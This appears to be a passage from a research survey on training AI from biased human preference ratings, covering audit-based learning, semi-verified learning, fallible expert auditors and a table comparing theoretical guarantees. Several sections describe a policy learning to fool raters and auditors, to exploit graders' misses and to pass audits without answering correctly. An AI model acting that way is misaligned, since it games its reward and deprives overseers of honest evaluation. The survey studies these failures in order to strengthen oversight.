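Here d is the number of features. V measures how complicated the boundary is between the questions on which a rater is reliable and the rest, and it equals d + 1 for a straight boundary. The tolerance is the largest bias a trusted rater may have.

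With 20 features, a straight boundary and audits in 5% of rounds, the first term is about 0.2 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Auditing a quarter as often doubles this term. The last term never shrinks, so if trusted raters can be off by 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 0.05 per round forever.

The analysis also suggests erring toward distrust, because trusting a bad rater leaves a bias that more data can't remove, while distrusting a good one only wastes data. Discarding half of the good ratings makes the ordinary learning term about 1.4 times as large. This makes it somewhat less worrying that, as Nik Khah found, language models often call an honest reporter a liar even when they have a verified record. But that error also depended on irrelevant details. For the Qwen models it was more common when the record checked one round rather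 than another, and for Llama it depended partly on which letter stood for "honest".

Ghasemi and Crowley's lower bound shows that a learner needs on the order of 1/(pμ) rounds to discover which of the two truths holds, or about 200 rounds with 5% audits and a tenth of prompts in dispute. Over a long run, the loss from those rounds is far smaller than the upper bound allows. The lower bound therefore doesn't establish their claim that their dependence on the audit rate is the best possible, and a better algorithm might need fewer audits.

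The algorithm was tested in a simulation with two honest raters and eight corrupted ones. Five of the corrupted raters gave every answer a score near the maximum, and the other three told the truth on half of the questions and reversed their scores on the rest. A standard learner that took the ratings at face value kept losing reward at a steady rate, and one that used the median rating did even worse. The audit-based learner's total loss levelled off near 100. Below an audit rate of about 1%, it failed to learn which raters were reliable. Its performance improved steeply as the rate rose to about 5%, and little after that.

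The figure of 80% makes the test sound harder than it was. The five flatterers give every answer the same score, so they don't affect comparisons between answers. Of the other five raters, two are honest, and three lie on the same half of the questions and tell the truth on the rest. The two researchers also describe a learner that ignores the ratings and uses only the audits, but their written results don't report how it did, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings added.

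The theorem also assumes that an audit will, more than half the time, correctly show whether a rater is reliable on that kind of question. This is doubtful for a rater who praises everything, because that rater agrees with every audit of a good answer. As the policy improves, most of the answers it picks are good, so the rater looks more and more reliable. In the simulation, trust in these raters did fall to a low level, but a developer would be safer auditing some of the rejected answers too.

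### A small honest minority

Earlier theory shows how much a few trusted ratings can help if some raters are honest on every kind of question. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a large crowd in which an unknown share α of raters is reliable and the rest may collude. A manager wants to find the best items, such as the top half, and can rate a few personally.

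Reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, so they form a cluster containing a share α of the crowd. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, and the manager's ratings show which one to trust. Two raters may have rated no items in common, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a few patterns that many raters share. It tolerates reliable raters who are harsher or more lenient than the manager, and noise in the manager's ratings as long as they are right on average.

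The manager's workload doesn't grow with the number of raters or items. To pick half the items with average quality within 0.1 of the best possible, the manager needs on the order of 200 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for raters is much less practical, at about 300,000 ratings each if 40% of them are reliable, though Steinhardt and colleagues think this number could probably come down.

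*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea from ratings to learning in general. In list-decodable learning, the learner may give several answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. In semi-verified learning, the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a small verified one. The two are closely related, because about log m verified examples are enough to choose from a list of m answers. In the 5-to-5 vote, the list would contain "A is better" and "B is better", and the audit would choose between them.

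The final answer is still not perfectly accurate. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) explains that the error in typical results depends on the honest share and doesn't shrink as clean examples accumulate. One reason is that the lists were imprecise, which *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) aims to fix.

Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, proved a result closer to preference labels, since their workers can also compare pairs of items. Their algorithm works even when 80% of the workers are adversarial. It accepts the majority's answer on an item if the majority is large enough that it must include honest workers. Otherwise it asks a trusted expert and removes the workers who were wrong. Adversaries must therefore tell the truth or risk removal. The number of expert checks doesn't grow with the dataset.

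The guarantee requires a strict standard of honesty. If 20% of workers are honest, each honest worker must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on every item, and the expert must never be wrong. People comparing two nearly equal answers can't meet that standard.

All three results require a group of consistently reliable raters, and it isn't clear that preference data contain one. The 60/40 split in the running example could arise because 40% of raters always choose the correction and 60% always choose flattery, in which case a handful of audits can identify the honest group. But it could also arise because every rater chooses flattery 60% of the time. Then there is no honest group to find, and audits can only replace the ratings on mixed pairs. Dataset averages can't distinguish these two cases, but a developer with several labels from each rater on mixed pairs could.

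Either way, the developer should audit mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. A random 5% of the 1,000 comparisons would include only about five such pairs, so using all fifty audits on mixed pairs would give ten times as much evidence about the bias. Choosing them requires an agreement detector but no knowledge of the facts.

### When the auditor is wrong

Physics provides a good test of expert audits, because the answers are definite and the auditors are specialists. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts and gave them to AI agents. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they rechecked them with the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and after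 correction all of these answers were right.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed test questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly failed. On three tests drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to a faulty question, answer key or grading program, and four to the model. After experts corrected or removed faulty questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%.

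These figures don't mean that answer keys are usually wrong, because the reviewers of the three public-source tests looked only at questions where the model and the official verdict disagreed. Suppose a key is wrong on 5% of questions, and the model's errors are independent of the key's. Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the key is at fault in about 11% of disagreements if the model is wrong on 30% of questions, and in about 84% if the model is wrong on 1%. A disagreement with the auditor is therefore weaker evidence against a better model, and a developer who trains a strong model on every such verdict would teach it the auditor's mistakes.

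The guarantee survives random mistakes by auditors if there are enough audits. In Ghasemi and Crowley's bound, the number of audits needed grows with the inverse square of the auditors' margin over chance, so auditors who are right 60% of the time need 16 times as many audits as auditors who are right 90% of the time. But the guarantee no longer holds for any kind of question on which auditors are wrong more often than right.

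Training could push auditors past that point. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, raters who could consult the passage approved 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers. An auditor working under the same time limit would probably do little better. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude corrupted audits from their analysis and assume that each rater stays reliable on the same kinds of question. A policy that learns new ways to persuade people could break both assumptions.

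Nobody has tested this directly by training a language model against human auditors. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose assistant learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations despite vetoes by another model. Rewarding a policy for passing an audit turns the audit into another rating, so the policy has the same incentive to look good to the auditor as to any other rater.

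One precaution is decoupling, in which auditors establish the facts before they read the answer, although a policy could still learn which topics the auditors get wrong. The developer can also keep some audits out of training and use them only to measure the result. If the policy does much better on the audits it trains on than on an independent check by other auditors, it has probably learned to satisfy the first auditors rather than to answer correctly.

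### The guarantees compared

The verdicts below concern raters who make some random slips, lean towards agreement on a minority of prompts and sometimes believe persuasive errors.

| Guarantee | Key assumption | Evidence on the assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels remove the effect of random flips (Chowdhury and colleagues) | One flip rate below one half, whatever the answers contain | Raters chose wrong agreement in 50–58% of the relevant pairs and wrong pushback in 26–41% | Fails, except for slips and guessing |
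| Learning works with a different flip rate for each item (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos) | Raters are right more often than wrong on every item | Wrong agreement won 58% and 55% of the relevant pairs in two datasets | Fails on those pairs |
| Lost reward shrinks with the corrupted share (Mandal and colleagues) | A limited share and answers that vary enough in every feature | Excess agreement affects roughly 1.5–5.8% of comparisons with a claim, but few pairs vary agreement | Survives in part, for average reward only |
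| Rare errors stop mattering as data accumulate (Bukharin and colleagues, Ni and Lai) | Bad labels grow more slowly than the dataset | A stable bias spoils a steady share | Fails |
| Agreement with false beliefs doesn't rise (Shapira and colleagues) | The developer can detect false beliefs and agreement | An AI grader matched people on 92% of answers, but optimisation exploits the misses | Survives in part |
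| Decoupled approval preserves the right ranking (Uesato and colleagues) | Corruption adds the same amount whichever action the rater scores | Supporting arguments raised the ratings of the wrong answers they came with | Fails for persuasive answers |
| Decoupled reports reveal the true reward (Everitt and colleagues) | A safe observer, or enough independent ones | Raters can share misconceptions | Survives in part, with a safe observer |
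| A quantiliser limits how much more often a bad answer appears (Taylor) | The starting model rarely fools raters | Plausible for elaborate manipulation but not for sycophancy | Survives in part |
| A model of raters' beliefs recovers the true reward (Lang and colleagues) | Known beliefs and no remaining ambiguity | It has worked only in toy examples, and training can make raters' beliefs outdated | Survives in part, in toy examples |
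| Occasional audits make biased ratings usable (Ghasemi and Crowley) | Audits beat chance on every kind of question, and each rater's reliable areas stay fixed | Experts err where strong models disagree with them, and training can make wrong answers more convincing | Survives in part |
| A few verified examples rescue a mostly bad dataset (Charikar and colleagues, Zeng and Shen) | A minority of the data or raters is reliable throughout | Dataset averages don't show whether such a minority exists | Survives in part |
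| No method can always succeed from ratings alone (Ghasemi and Crowley, with the repaired proof) | At most half of the raters are honest on some prompts | Raters chose wrong agreement at least half the time in all three datasets | Survives |
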